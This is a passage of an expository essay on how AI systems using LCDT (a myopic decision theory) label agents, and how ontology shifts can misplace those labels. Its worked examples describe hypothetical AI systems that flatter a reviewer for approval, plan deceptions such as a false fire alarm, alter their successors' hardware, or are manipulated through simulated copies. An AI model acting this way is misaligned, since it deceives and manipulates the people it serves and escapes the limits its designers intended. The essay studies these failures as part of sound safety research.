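The reply was that repetition gives a natural way to separate mechanism variables from the others. Kenton and colleagues use the example of an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and sees what it pays. Its policy in the second round depends on its first pick and payout, and that payout depended on the machine's settings. Removing the first pick and payout from the model leaves a direct arrow from the settings to the later policy. The settings from both rounds are then merged into a single mechanism variable, as are the policies. An intervention on a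 merged variable changes it in both rounds, while an observation reads its value in the second. The merged model has an arrow from the payout's mechanism to the policy, so the agent-discovery algorithms identify the agent.

This works well for slot machines because their play is already divided into rounds. A household robot has one continuous stream of experience, which someone has to divide into rounds. Suppose a person learns halfway through a conversation that the door is jammed. The news counts as an observation if the whole conversation is one round, and as a change to a mechanism if each sentence is a round. Leventov makes the related point that people who reflect on what they are doing can change their policy after a single event, and that others can foresee this and plan for it.

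Rounds can also be very long. Another commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The reply was that it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat's behaviour reflects its designers' decisions. A robot doctor that labelled reflexes as policies for this reason would plan as if tapping a patient's knee had no effect.

### The general argument

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues, extends the point to all systems and all tests. It starts from an account of agency, largely due to Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a further choice, and they call the collection of these choices a frame.

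Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is optimal. They anticipate the objection that this only settles which system the question is about, and they don't rely on the boundary alone to make their case.

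The next condition is meant to separate a bird flapping its wings from a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. The argument here relies on the causal test, and its claim is that one plausible set of variables can reveal an agent where another plausible set reveals none. The model of the mouse and its footprints supports this claim if one accepts the model as plausible, but the actor-critic and thermometer examples don't go that far, because every version of them contains an agent.

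Goals are a problem because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20°. A reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Deciding whether a goal is meaningful therefore requires an additional principle, such as a preference for simple goals. Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary, which is the weakest step in their argument. Some principles may be better than others even though behaviour alone doesn't determine a system's goal. Experiments such as rewiring the heater can also rule out some goals, because a thermostat that was aiming at 20° would change its signal in response.

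A mouse's policy of going wherever the cheese is can look adaptive, because the mouse's movements change with what it sees, or fixed, because the rule never changes. An earlier theorem by Abel and others makes Leventov's objection more general by showing that one can describe any policy either way, depending on which changes in behaviour one counts.

Given a boundary, a system is an agent exactly when it meets the other three conditions. It doesn't follow that agency depends on a frame just because each of those conditions does. For example, whether a house is on the left of a road depends on which way one is facing, and so does whether it is on the right, but it is never on both sides whichever way one faces. The argument must also assume that one can combine the choices freely and that the system meets each condition under at least one acceptable choice. Then the system is an agent in some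 frame, and one can make it a non-agent by changing a single choice.

With these additions the argument works for thermostats, but it may not work for people, because a healthy adult may count as an agent under every acceptable set of choices. Physics also has facts that are the same for every observer. The time between two events depends on the observer's motion, but if light could travel from one event to the other, all observers agree on which came first. Abel and colleagues could still be right that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame, even if all reasonable frames gave the same result for people. They describe their case as purely philosophical and don't offer a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof.

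There seems to be no published reply devoted to this argument, though others have taken up its conclusion. The forum post *A Phylogeny of Agents* asks what kind of agent an ant colony is, given that disciplines describe it so differently. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) accepts that tests applied from outside, including the causal test, may give different answers depending on the level of agency the observer assumes. It proposes examining how a system initiates its own acts instead. If this succeeded, the frame would come from the system rather than the observer. But a designer would still have to find that system among the variables of a learned model, which may be the colours of cells.

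### Relative but not arbitrary

Agent labels could be relative to a frame even if some frames are much better than others for a given purpose. For example, a train can be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and standing still relative to its passengers. Both descriptions are correct, but only the speed relative to the track is useful for working out when to brake.

In *How Do Causes Depend on Us*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael distinguishes several ways in which claims about causes can depend on people, and two of them are useful for thinking about agents. First, a claim's truth can depend on a hidden parameter whose value the context supplies. For example, "the thermometer is a decision" is true or false only given a set of variables. Second, a claim can describe the physical world without mentioning people, while facts about people explain why they care about that claim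 rather than the many others that do the same. The choice of variables may depend on people in this second way. Human interests would then explain why anyone tracks mice rather than grey squares, but they would not make it true that the mouse adapts.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a standard for judging such choices. It considers pictures of 900 dots, in stripes of ten black and ten white, with random errors added. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. "Stripes, except for these dots" is shorter if there aren't too many errors. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Real patterns also support prediction, so someone who bets on the stripes and allows for the errors will make money.

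His main example is the Game of Life, a grid much like the one in the lattice objection. Each cell is on or off, and a single rule sets its next state from its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. The cells never move, but certain patterns of five "on" cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and one can predict a lot by tracking them instead of the individual cells. In principle, one could build a computer from gliders and similar objects and program it to play chess. Someone who knew this could predict the grid by working out a good player's next move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. This would take far less computation, though the prediction would sometimes fail because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

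The same is true of people. It's easy to predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them, but hopeless to do it by tracing every nerve signal. This answers part of the lattice objection. The chess player is really there in the grid, though not in any particular cell, because describing the grid in terms of chess moves lets us predict a lot with little work. The same reasoning explains why "the rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock" is a bad description, since it predicts nothing more than "the rock stays where it is" does.

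### When two frames both work

Dennett's standard can rule out frames that predict badly, but it does not always leave only one. In one of his examples, Jones bets on a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Brown is right more often, but Jones does less work for each bet and can make more of them, so both may get rich. Dennett thinks the choice between them depends on practical matters, such as how dangerous errors are and how much calculation one can do.

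In an example from Dennett, Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her well over many years, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she kills herself, Jones can count it as one of his occasional errors, just as Brown does when he is wrong about what she orders for dinner. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, and that the choice would then be up to the observer.

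Brown and Jones at least agree that Ella is an agent, which is all LCDT requires. Two good frames cause more trouble when only one of them contains agents. Suppose a robot has to help empty a stadium. One model follows each spectator and what they want, while another treats the crowd as a fluid flowing towards the exits. If both accurately predict how many people will reach each gate, both describe real patterns. The fluid model takes much less computation, so it may well be the better choice on Dennett's practical grounds. But it has no variable for any spectator's decision, so an LCDT robot that used it could plan to redirect the crowd with a false fire alarm.

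Treating people as agents makes prediction easier, but how much easier also depends on who is predicting. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently detailed physical description would predict behaviour better than talk of beliefs and desires, but argues that using it usually takes too much work. He was writing about human observers. A system with far more computing power might be able to use a component-level model of a person for some tasks. If that model predicted better, the system would have no reason, by Dennett's standard, to keep the variable with the agent label.

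## How a revised model can split, merge or dissolve agents

A system that finds a better way to predict people's behavior may stop representing them as individuals. Its new variables may stand for groups, for parts of a person, or for a person together with some of their surroundings. This kind of ontology shift can misplace the agent labels even if every prediction stays accurate.

### Four kinds of change

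A revised model can split one agent into several. Suppose a purchasing system buys parts from a supplier, and its model has a single labelled variable, *Firm*, for the price and delivery date the supplier offers. After a year, the system predicts the offers better by modelling the staff: an assistant who passes on requests, a manager who sets the price and a clerk who schedules deliveries. The old label on *Firm* covered the clerk, but if only the manager inherits it, the system can plan to lie to the clerk about when it needs the parts.

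A revised model can also merge several agents into one variable. A trading system might start with a variable for each trader's orders and later find that it loses little by tracking only the market price. The price depends on what all the traders decide, but no single trader sets it. If the price has no agent label, the system can plan to push it up with a false rumour, and the people who would believe the rumour no longer appear in the model. If the price does have a label, the system plans as if its own orders did not move the price, which is a bad assumption for a large fund.

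A revised model can dissolve an agent into parts that are not agents, as in Shimi and Hubinger's example of a human modelled as interacting components. Such a *component-level model* might replace the human with separate variables for perception, valuation and movement, with no obvious place for the agent label.

Finally, a revised model can move an agent's boundary without changing the number of agents. A delivery robot may at first treat a person in a wheelchair as one moving thing and label its path as a decision. A better model separates the person, who works the controls, from the chair, which rolls when anything pushes it. If the label stays with the person's use of the controls, the robot can plan to push the chair out of its way while the person is still in it.

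### A worked example of a dissolved agent

The following example is not from the literature, and its numbers are illustrative. A system writes a report for a person, who may approve it. Approval is worth 1 to the system. A flattering report wins approval with probability 0.9 but takes extra work, which subtracts 0.05 from the system's payoff. An honest report takes no extra work and wins approval with probability 0.5.

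In the system's first model, arrows run from *Report* to *Person* and from *Person* to *Approval*. *Person* has an agent label, so LCDT cuts the arrow into it and averages over a fixed prior on reports. If the prior gives each kind of report probability one half, the person approves with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, whatever the system writes. Honesty is worth 0.70 and flattery 0.65, so the system is honest. Any other prior would lead to the same choice, because it would change both values by the same amount.

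Now suppose the system replaces *Person* with three variables, *Perception*, *Valuation* and *Movement*, which form a chain from *Report* to *Approval*. The new model gives each kind of report the same probability of approval as the old one did. But if none of the three new variables is labelled as an agent, LCDT cuts no arrows. Flattery is then worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 and honesty 0.50, so the system flatters.

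Labelling only *Movement* as an agent restores the first result. LCDT then cuts the arrow from *Valuation* to *Movement*, so the system expects the person to click "approve" with probability 0.70 whatever it writes.

| Labelled variables | Value of honesty | Value of flattery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Person*, as one variable | 0.70 | 0.65 | Honest |
| None of the three components | 0.50 | 0.85 | Flattering |
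| *Movement* only | 0.70 | 0.65 | Honest |

A label on *Perception* or *Valuation* alone would work just as well here. The labelling procedure can miss parts of the person, as long as there is a label on every path that runs through the person to something the system's objective depends on.

This condition can fail if the model has a path that bypasses the label. Suppose the person wears a wristband that registers whether they are pleased, and the system gets an extra 0.10 whenever they are. A flattering report always pleases them and an honest one never does. The new path runs from *Valuation* to the wristband without passing through *Movement*. If only *Movement* has a label, flattery is worth 0.65 + 0.10 = 0.75 and honesty is still worth 0.70, so the system flatters again. If *Valuation* also has a label, the system expects half the bonus for either report, so honesty is worth 0.75 and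 flattery 0.70.

In the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, one commenter objected that LCDT should not be free to influence an agent merely because the model represents it as a collection of non-agents. A reply said that the model should represent the fact that it is splitting an agent and still treat the whole as something it cannot influence. This is the right aim for the flattery example, but it requires the model to keep a record of which parts make up the whole.

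When an LCDT system simulates a person to imitate them, it can improve the simulation only by changing parts that have no agent label. A reply in the discussion suggested that building the simulation entirely from unlabeled parts might be good, because it would avoid creating agents inside the computer. But a system that can describe a simulated person without agent labels can presumably describe a real one the same way. The same reply described splitting decision nodes into smaller computations as a problem for every theory based on CDT.

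### The system's copies and successors

LCDT also cuts the arrows into the system's own later decisions, so the system has to identify these in its model as well as other people's decisions. Suppose the system runs as two copies on two servers, with the same program and the same input. Two models can predict the same behaviour from the copies but represent their decisions differently. One has a separate decision node for each copy, so neither copy's choice causes the other's, and each copy takes the other's behaviour as given. The other has a single variable for the program's output, so choosing an output sets the behaviour of both copies, and the system can plan for them to act together.

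The same thing can happen over time, for example in a plan that needs one step today and another tomorrow. Each step subtracts 1 from the system's payoff, and completing both adds 5. If tomorrow's step is a separate, labelled decision, the system assigns it a fixed probability. At a probability of 0.1, today's step has an expected return of 0.5 but subtracts 1, so the system does not start. But if a revised model merges the two decisions into one variable, *Policy*, the system can choose both steps together. This adds 5 and subtracts 2, so the system starts.

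Shimi and Hubinger recognise that an LCDT system might begin a long-term project, such as building a factory, if its prior makes it confident that its later self will continue the work. Merging its present and later decisions removes the need for this confidence, so the system can make any long-term plan that does not rely on influencing another agent.

If a system retrains itself or writes a new version of its program, the new version might count as the same agent or a different one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares formal agents that treat this differently. Some assume that their current policy will choose their later actions, while others assume that whatever policy they have by then will choose them. LCDT treats both cases the same, because its cut applies to any successor with a labelled decision node, whether that successor is a later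 self or another agent.

A system's successor might not have an agent label, because the system can easily describe it as hardware and files. A commenter on LCDT imagined a system that accepts that it could never influence its future self, but finds that changing a few logic gates in a processor would achieve its goal. This is the same problem as in the flattery example, with the system's successor in place of the person.

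Someone else can manipulate an LCDT system by running copies of it, even if the system labels agents correctly. Another comment describes a hostile agent that simulates 1,000 copies of the system and rewards each copy for taking an action the agent wants. If the system thinks it is equally likely to be any of the copies or the original, it assigns a probability of 1,000/1,001 to being a copy, and the reward may determine its action. LCDT's cut doesn't prevent this if a simple program checks the action and gives the reward, because no agent lies on the path from the action to the reward.

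### Maps between coarse and fine models

To move a label from one model to another, we need to know how their variables correspond. Often one model is coarser, and an *abstraction map* computes the coarser model's variables from the finer model's. For a gas, such a map computes temperature and pressure from the motion of the molecules. For the purchasing system, it computes the supplier's offer from what the staff do.

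Such a map is useful for planning only if the two models agree about *interventions*, which set a variable from outside. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, make this precise. They call a coarse model an *exact transformation* of a fine one if every allowed intervention *i* on the fine model has a counterpart *i*′ on the coarse model, such that:

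map(what the fine model predicts after *i*) = what the coarse model predicts after *i*′.

For example, one can work out how heating changes the motion of every molecule in the fine model and then compute the temperature and pressure, or raise the temperature directly in the coarse model. Both routes must give the same probabilities. Every allowed intervention on the coarse model also needs at least one counterpart in the fine model. If one fine intervention adds to another, their coarse counterparts must be related in the same way.

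Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* describes a well-known failure using a hypothetical example in which one type of cholesterol, HDL, protects against heart disease and another, LDL, causes it. Each type is either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. Researchers who know only about the total might ask how setting it to medium affects the risk of heart disease. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if they do this by making HDL high and LDL low, but 0.8 if they make LDL high and HDL low.

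"Set total cholesterol to medium" is therefore ambiguous once the variable is split. A randomised trial would give a single answer, and nothing in the results would show that it depended on which diet or drug the researchers happened to use.

Splitting a variable can also be harmless for one outcome but not for another. In a variant of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, so it is 0.3 when the total is medium, whichever type is high. Another disease depends only on HDL, with probability 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low, so setting the total to medium still has no definite effect on that disease.

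This ambiguity affects LCDT because its cut also sets a variable from outside, replacing the rule for another agent's decision with a fixed distribution. In the report example, the person might approve because the report convinces them or because they click without reading it. They will follow the report's advice only if it convinces them. Knowing that the person approves with probability 0.70 is therefore enough to predict approval, but not how often they follow the advice.

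### Why an accurate map may not be enough

Whether a transformation is exact depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. A coarse model replaces the voters with three groups of 33, whose members all have the same probability of responding to each advertisement. If the only possible interventions are on whether the advertisements run, this model is an exact transformation of the original. But if someone can also make the third voter vote yes, the effect on the group's total is unclear, because this does not fix the other 32 votes. A system that used the coarse model would therefore have no clear way to represent pressure on a single voter.

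An exact transformation guarantees very little when few interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern show that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other if each has only one possible outcome and the only "intervention" is to do nothing. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a case where a transformation is exact even though a causal relationship has disappeared from the coarse model.

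A robot could easily have this problem, because it learns mostly from the effects of its own actions. Suppose a door opens exactly when a person turns the handle, and the robot has only varied whether it asks the person to open the door. Its data fit two models equally well. In the first, arrows run from *Robot* to *Person* and from *Person* to *Door*. In the second, *Robot* has separate arrows to *Person* and *Door*, and a shared random factor makes *Person* and *Door* always match.

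Both models give the same probabilities for everything the robot has tried, and both can have a correct label on *Person*. But in the model with separate arrows, the cut does not remove the arrow from *Robot* to *Door*. An LCDT robot using this model would plan as if its words opened the door, and it could lie to the person whenever a lie worked better than a request.

Beckers and Halpern define a stricter relation, *strong abstraction*, that rules out this pair of models. The map itself determines which interventions correspond, and the models must agree after every possible intervention on the coarse variables. In the door example, one such intervention stops the person from turning the handle, and the two models then disagree about the door. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also builds on Beckers and Halpern's definitions, on the grounds that exact transformations are "arguably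 too flexible." To apply the stricter standard to agent labels, someone needs to know what would happen if a person acted differently for reasons unrelated to the robot.

### Inheriting labels through a map

The simplest way to carry a label across an ontology shift is to pass it through the map. This works best with what Beckers and Halpern call a *constructive abstraction*, in which the fine variables, apart from any left over, fall into separate clusters that each determine one coarse variable. In the report example, *Perception*, *Valuation* and *Movement* form the cluster for *Person*, so all three can inherit its label and the system stays honest.

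Labelling the whole cluster may be unnecessary for LCDT, since a detailed model of a person also includes their heartbeat and reflexes. One could label only the variables with arrows that leave the cluster. In the version with the wristband, these are *Movement* and *Valuation*. Every path through the person passes through at least one of them, so the person keeps the protection they had before. This only works if the clusters are right. In the wheelchair example, the cluster includes the chair, and someone has to decide whether the chair's movement should keep the label.

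Merging is harder because the new variable may combine labelled and unlabelled ones. A market price, for example, depends on traders' decisions, but also on the weather and the rules of the exchange. If the merged variable gets a label whenever any of its parts has one, labels will spread to almost everything that people affect. But if every part must have a label, the traders lose their protection as soon as the model merges them with the weather.

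Coarse variables can also overlap. In Beckers and Halpern's example, a detailed model gives an object's mass, height and velocity, while a coarser model gives its kinetic and potential energy, which both depend on the mass. Similarly, if a model groups people both by family and by employer, one person's decision can contribute to two variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so even a strict match between two models does not guarantee that each coarse variable has its own separate cluster of detailed variables.

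Someone also has to find the map. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes two main frameworks, and researchers have used both to learn abstractions. The first uses a single function from the values of one model to the values of the other. The second also has an explicit map between the variables, which is more useful for labels because a label belongs to a variable. More than one map may fit, and Rubenstein and colleagues give no criterion for choosing among exact transformations.

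### Adapting a method for goals

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to find a map when nobody supplies one. The problem there concerns goals. If a system's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the motion of atoms, it is unclear what the goal means in a new physics that has no atoms among its basic objects. The method translates the goal in five steps:

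1. Describe the old and new ontologies as finite sets of possible states. For each, give the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
2. Set up two translations, one from new states to old states and one back. A translation can be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3.
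3. Measure how well the translations work. For each action, start in a new state, translate it into the old ontology, predict the result there, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new ontology's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction, and make similar comparisons for the sensor readings.
4. Adjust both translations to make the total mismatch as small as possible. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other.
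5. To evaluate a new state, translate it into the old ontology and apply the old utility function.

In de Blanc's example, a system wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, and then learns that there are five. It can sense when it is at either end, but the middle squares look alike. A program that started from random translations between the two models and improved them step by step found several different solutions. In the best of ten runs, the new ends corresponded to the old ends with near certainty, while the middle square corresponded to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third square with probability 0.496. The goal still gave a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square.

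One could carry over agent labels instead by replacing the utility function in the last step with a function that is 1 for labelled states and 0 for the others. Suppose a guard at the old second square decides whether to let the robot pass, so the states there are labelled. The new middle square then gets a value of 0.503. With a threshold of 0.5, it gets the label by a margin of 0.003, and another run might reverse the result.

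Goals and labels also differ more deeply. Goals concern states, which describe the whole world at one moment, whereas a label belongs to one variable. If two people and a machine all act at once, labelling the state doesn't identify which of them are agents. The adaptation must therefore translate between variables as well as states.

de Blanc also requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on what their states are called. This is sensible, since a system may invent its own names. But it means that two states are interchangeable if they respond to actions and appear to the sensors in the same way, even if one contains a guard and the other a machine that imitates the guard. The method is also, as de Blanc admits, ad hoc, limited to models with finitely many states, and too slow for large ontologies.

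Exact transformations can be chained without loss, but a learned map will rarely be exact, so small errors can add up over many revisions. If each revision independently kept a given label with probability 0.99, the label would survive 100 revisions with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

### Running a test for agency again

A designer could ignore the old labels and apply a test for agency to each new model. This helps when the new model replaces a single firm with its individual staff, because the test can identify a clerk as an agent even if nobody had thought about the clerk before. It can also find agents that did not exist when the designer chose the first labels.

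However, the test has to use the new variables, and there may be none that pass once an agent has been dissolved. In the report example, *Valuation* may pass the causal test if the model includes how people learn to value different things. If the model contains only fixed probabilities, none of the three components passes, and the system flatters. As in the actor-critic example, the result also depends on how finely the model divides a system.

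The test that compares agent models with device models can also remove a person's agent label when the system gets better at predicting the person mechanically. Suppose the agent models make a person's behaviour nine times as probable as the device models do, which gives a probability of 90% that the person is an agent. The system then learns a much better mechanical model, and the device models make the behaviour 100 times as probable as before. The probability that the person is an agent falls to 9/(9 + 100), or about 8%, although the person has not changed. Better mechanical prediction is a likely reason for a system to adopt a component-level model, so this test tends to remove the label just when the system adopts one.

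Merging variables can cause the opposite error. A market price might pass the causal test, because traders would bid differently if the price they agreed on had different effects on their profits. The price would then be labelled a single agent, although thousands of people set it. For LCDT, it would be better to label each trader's orders as an agent's decisions instead of the price, but the orders are no longer in the model.

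### Keeping the old model for the labels

A system could also keep its old model for labelling and use the new one for everything else. In the report example, the old model would still contain *Person*, so the system would treat the probability of approval as 0.70 whatever it writes. The new model would predict everything that doesn't depend on the person. Shimi and Hubinger mention a similar idea, applying LCDT to learned world models with several levels.

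The two models still have to be connected. Fixing the person's decision in the old model requires setting values for perception, valuation and movement in the new one, and many combinations amount to approval. This is the cholesterol problem again. If the system fixes only the click, it can still get reward from the wristband by flattering the person.

An old model also goes out of date. Suppose the company hires a second reviewer who reads the reports before the first one. The new model includes this reviewer but the old one doesn't, so the system can plan to flatter the second reviewer to get an unfavourable report quietly corrected. The designer could add the new reviewer to the old model and keep its probabilities up to date, but then the old model is learning too, and someone has to make sure its variables don't shift. If the system avoids these problems by planning entirely in the old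 model, it gives up the better predictions that were the reason for the revision.

The three methods can make up for some of each other's gaps. A map can preserve the label of a person whom the revised model breaks into components, and a new test can find the reviewer who was missing from the old model. But when the methods give different results, the designer still has to decide which one is right.

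### Cases the old labels never settled

Sometimes no method can recover the right label because the old model never determined one. Suppose everything labelled an agent in the old model had a human body, could talk, and adapted its behaviour when the consequences changed, and nothing else had any of these features. The rules "label whatever has a human body" and "label whatever adapts" would then give the same labels. So would any rule that gave the three features weights adding up to 1 and labelled whatever scored 1.

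The system then encounters an automated assistant that answers someone's messages. The assistant talks and adapts but has no body, so the rules conflict. AI safety researchers call this *model splintering*. A category works well in the old model, but several natural ways of extending it to the new one give different answers. In the flattery example, the old label clearly covered the person, and the difficulty was keeping it on the right variables. Here, even a perfect record of the old labels would not settle whether the assistant should be labeled an agent.

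A more detailed model doesn't always cause splintering. If the system learns to distinguish people by their voices, every person still has all three features and the rules still agree. Deciding which extensions are natural also takes some judgement, because one can always write a rule that labels everything as before except for one particular assistant. To exclude such rules, the designer has to prefer simple ones, and what counts as simple depends partly on the variables in the model.

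Splintering can be easy to miss when it happens in small steps. Suppose everything originally labelled as an agent both talked and had a body. The system then moves to a model that records only whether something talks, and labels everything that does. A later model distinguishes talking from having a body. Comparing it only with the previous model reveals no ambiguity, because the rule is already "label whatever talks". But the original examples don't settle whether the label should depend on talking, having a body or both. A designer who wants to detect splintering should therefore keep those examples and check each new model against them as well as the previous model.

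When the natural extensions disagree, the system can ask a person to decide. Until it has an answer, it can treat the assistant as an agent, which rules out plans to deceive the assistant but may also rule out useful plans. The person may not have an answer ready, since people's concept of an agent also developed in a world where talking, adapting and having a body went together.

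## Whether any good world model would keep the concept of an agent

Keeping agent labels stable would be much easier if every good world model contained the concept of an agent, because after each revision the system could find the new model's version of the concept and attach the labels there. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests that a world model may have "agent" as a *natural abstraction* and so tag agents by default. Shimi and Hubinger think large language models in particular might do this, because they have to reproduce many texts that use the concept of agency, openly or implicitly.

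### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The term comes from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. In his account, an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. For example, a mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and speed, but not each of its hairs, because the hairs' effects get lost in noise before they reach the mouse. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and machines converge on roughly the same ones. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post critical of the hypothesis, describes the summaries as "relatively low-dimensional", meaning that relatively few numbers are enough to state them.

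The hypothesis doesn't imply that every system uses every natural concept. Someone who has never seen snow may have no concept of it, but will pick it up from a few examples when snow falls. Similarly, a system might be able to learn the concept of an agent and still have no use for it in its current model.

Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim. Critics who reviewed his theory in 2023 worried that nobody had run a major experiment on it after about three years of work. He replied that he had made some simple checks on small image-recognition networks, and that his priority was to find the right theory quickly rather than to defend it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full time. It is also hard to say what would refute the hypothesis, since "a wide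 range" allows for exceptions, and two systems with different concepts could be among them.

For agents, the hypothesis could mean several things. Two good models of a parts supplier might each represent the same individuals, such as the assistant, the manager and the clerk. They might also share the category "agent" and put all three in it. Finally, they might agree on whether borderline cases, such as the software that reorders stock, are agents.

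Default tagging requires the models to share the category of agent. If they share only the individuals, a designer can label each one by hand and carry the labels over after a revision, but new individuals will have no label. Agreement about borderline cases becomes important when the system meets many of them. Wentworth's research included such cases from early on. AXRP's *15* (2022), a podcast interview about his plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, includes bacteria and financial markets among its topics.

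### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when a concept in one model must be recoverable from another. Two systems, Alice and Bob, have learned to make the same predictions about some observations, but they may explain those observations with different hidden variables, or *latents*. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make exactly the same predictions and have nothing in common internally. The theorem concerns when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latents Bob uses.

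They define two conditions. For two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, these are:

- **Mediation.** Given the latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two sets of rolls of a die with an unknown bias, then the bias is a mediator, because each set tells us about the other only through what it tells us about the bias.
- **Redundancy.** *X*₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is *X*₂ alone. In a photograph of a bicycle, any small patch of the frame reveals the frame's colour.

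A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. A thermometer gives the same reading in any part of the container, and once we know the temperature, observing the molecules in one part gives us no more information about those in a distant part.

The main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose *M* is a mediator and *R* is redundant. Once we fix the value of *M*, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. We can calculate *R* from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, so the two results are also independent. But both results are *R*, so they are always equal. Two independent quantities are always equal only if both are constant, so *R* has only one possible value once we know *M*.

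If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator that Bob uses determines it. If Bob's latent is also natural, the two latents determine each other.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent. This is trivially a mediator, because nothing is left to learn about *X*₁ once we know it. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if it can be worked out from *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so Alice's latent must be redundant, meaning it can be worked out from either variable alone.

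Real latents satisfy these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where an even chance between two possibilities is 1 bit of uncertainty and a known answer is 0. They show that:

uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

The mediation error is the dependence between the two observations that Bob's latent leaves unexplained. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Alice's latent left after seeing only one of the observations. For example, suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, mostly because the coin might be nearly fair. The mediation error is zero, so knowing the bias leaves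 at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same result.

In 2023, critics complained that Wentworth's earlier theorems held only at infinite distances. How fast a gear spins, for example, matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 bound partly answers this complaint because it applies to finite amounts of data.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities for *X*₁ and *X*₂ and divide the data into *X*₁ and *X*₂ in the same way. They can disagree about everything else. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists, and for many pairs of observations there isn't one.

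### Tea or coffee

The following example is invented. A person's goal is either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and stays the same for two weeks. On each of five days a week, the person orders the drink that fits the goal with probability 0.9, independently of the other days.

A single order leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the goal. A week of orders leaves much less:

| Orders in the week | Probability | Uncertainty left about the goal |
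|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 0.59 | 0.0003 bits |
| Four of one, one of the other | 0.33 | 0.015 bits |
| Three of one, two of the other | 0.08 | 0.47 bits |

The average is about 0.04 bits. The two weeks are also independent given the goal, so the goal is close to a natural latent over them.

Suppose a system replaces its simple model of the person with one that has hidden variables for taste receptors, caffeine tolerance and habit. If the new model gives the same probabilities for the orders and fully explains the connection between the two weeks, its hidden variables together leave at most 2 × 0.043 (about 0.09) bits of uncertainty about the goal. Anyone who knew the values of these variables could guess the goal correctly at least 95% of the time. The theorem therefore gives a guarantee for revisions like this one, which replace an agent with its parts.

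The guarantee depends on having enough data in each batch. With only one order in each, the bound would be 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits, which is almost no help because the goal is only 1 bit. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large batches.

### From a recoverable goal to an agent label

A thermostat's setting can be recovered in the same way. If it is either 18° or 22°, you can tell which from the morning's temperature readings alone, or from the afternoon's. The bias of a die and the temperature of a gas are natural latents too, and nobody wants LCDT to label those as agents. Being a natural latent might be a reason for a concept to survive, but it doesn't distinguish agents from other things.

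A designer still needs a test for agency to separate the person from the die, such as whether the person would press a different button if someone swapped the drinks in the machine. The theorem cannot provide this test because it covers the probabilities of observations, not the effects of interventions. The door example in the previous section showed that LCDT can make different cuts in two models that make the same predictions about everything the robot has tried.

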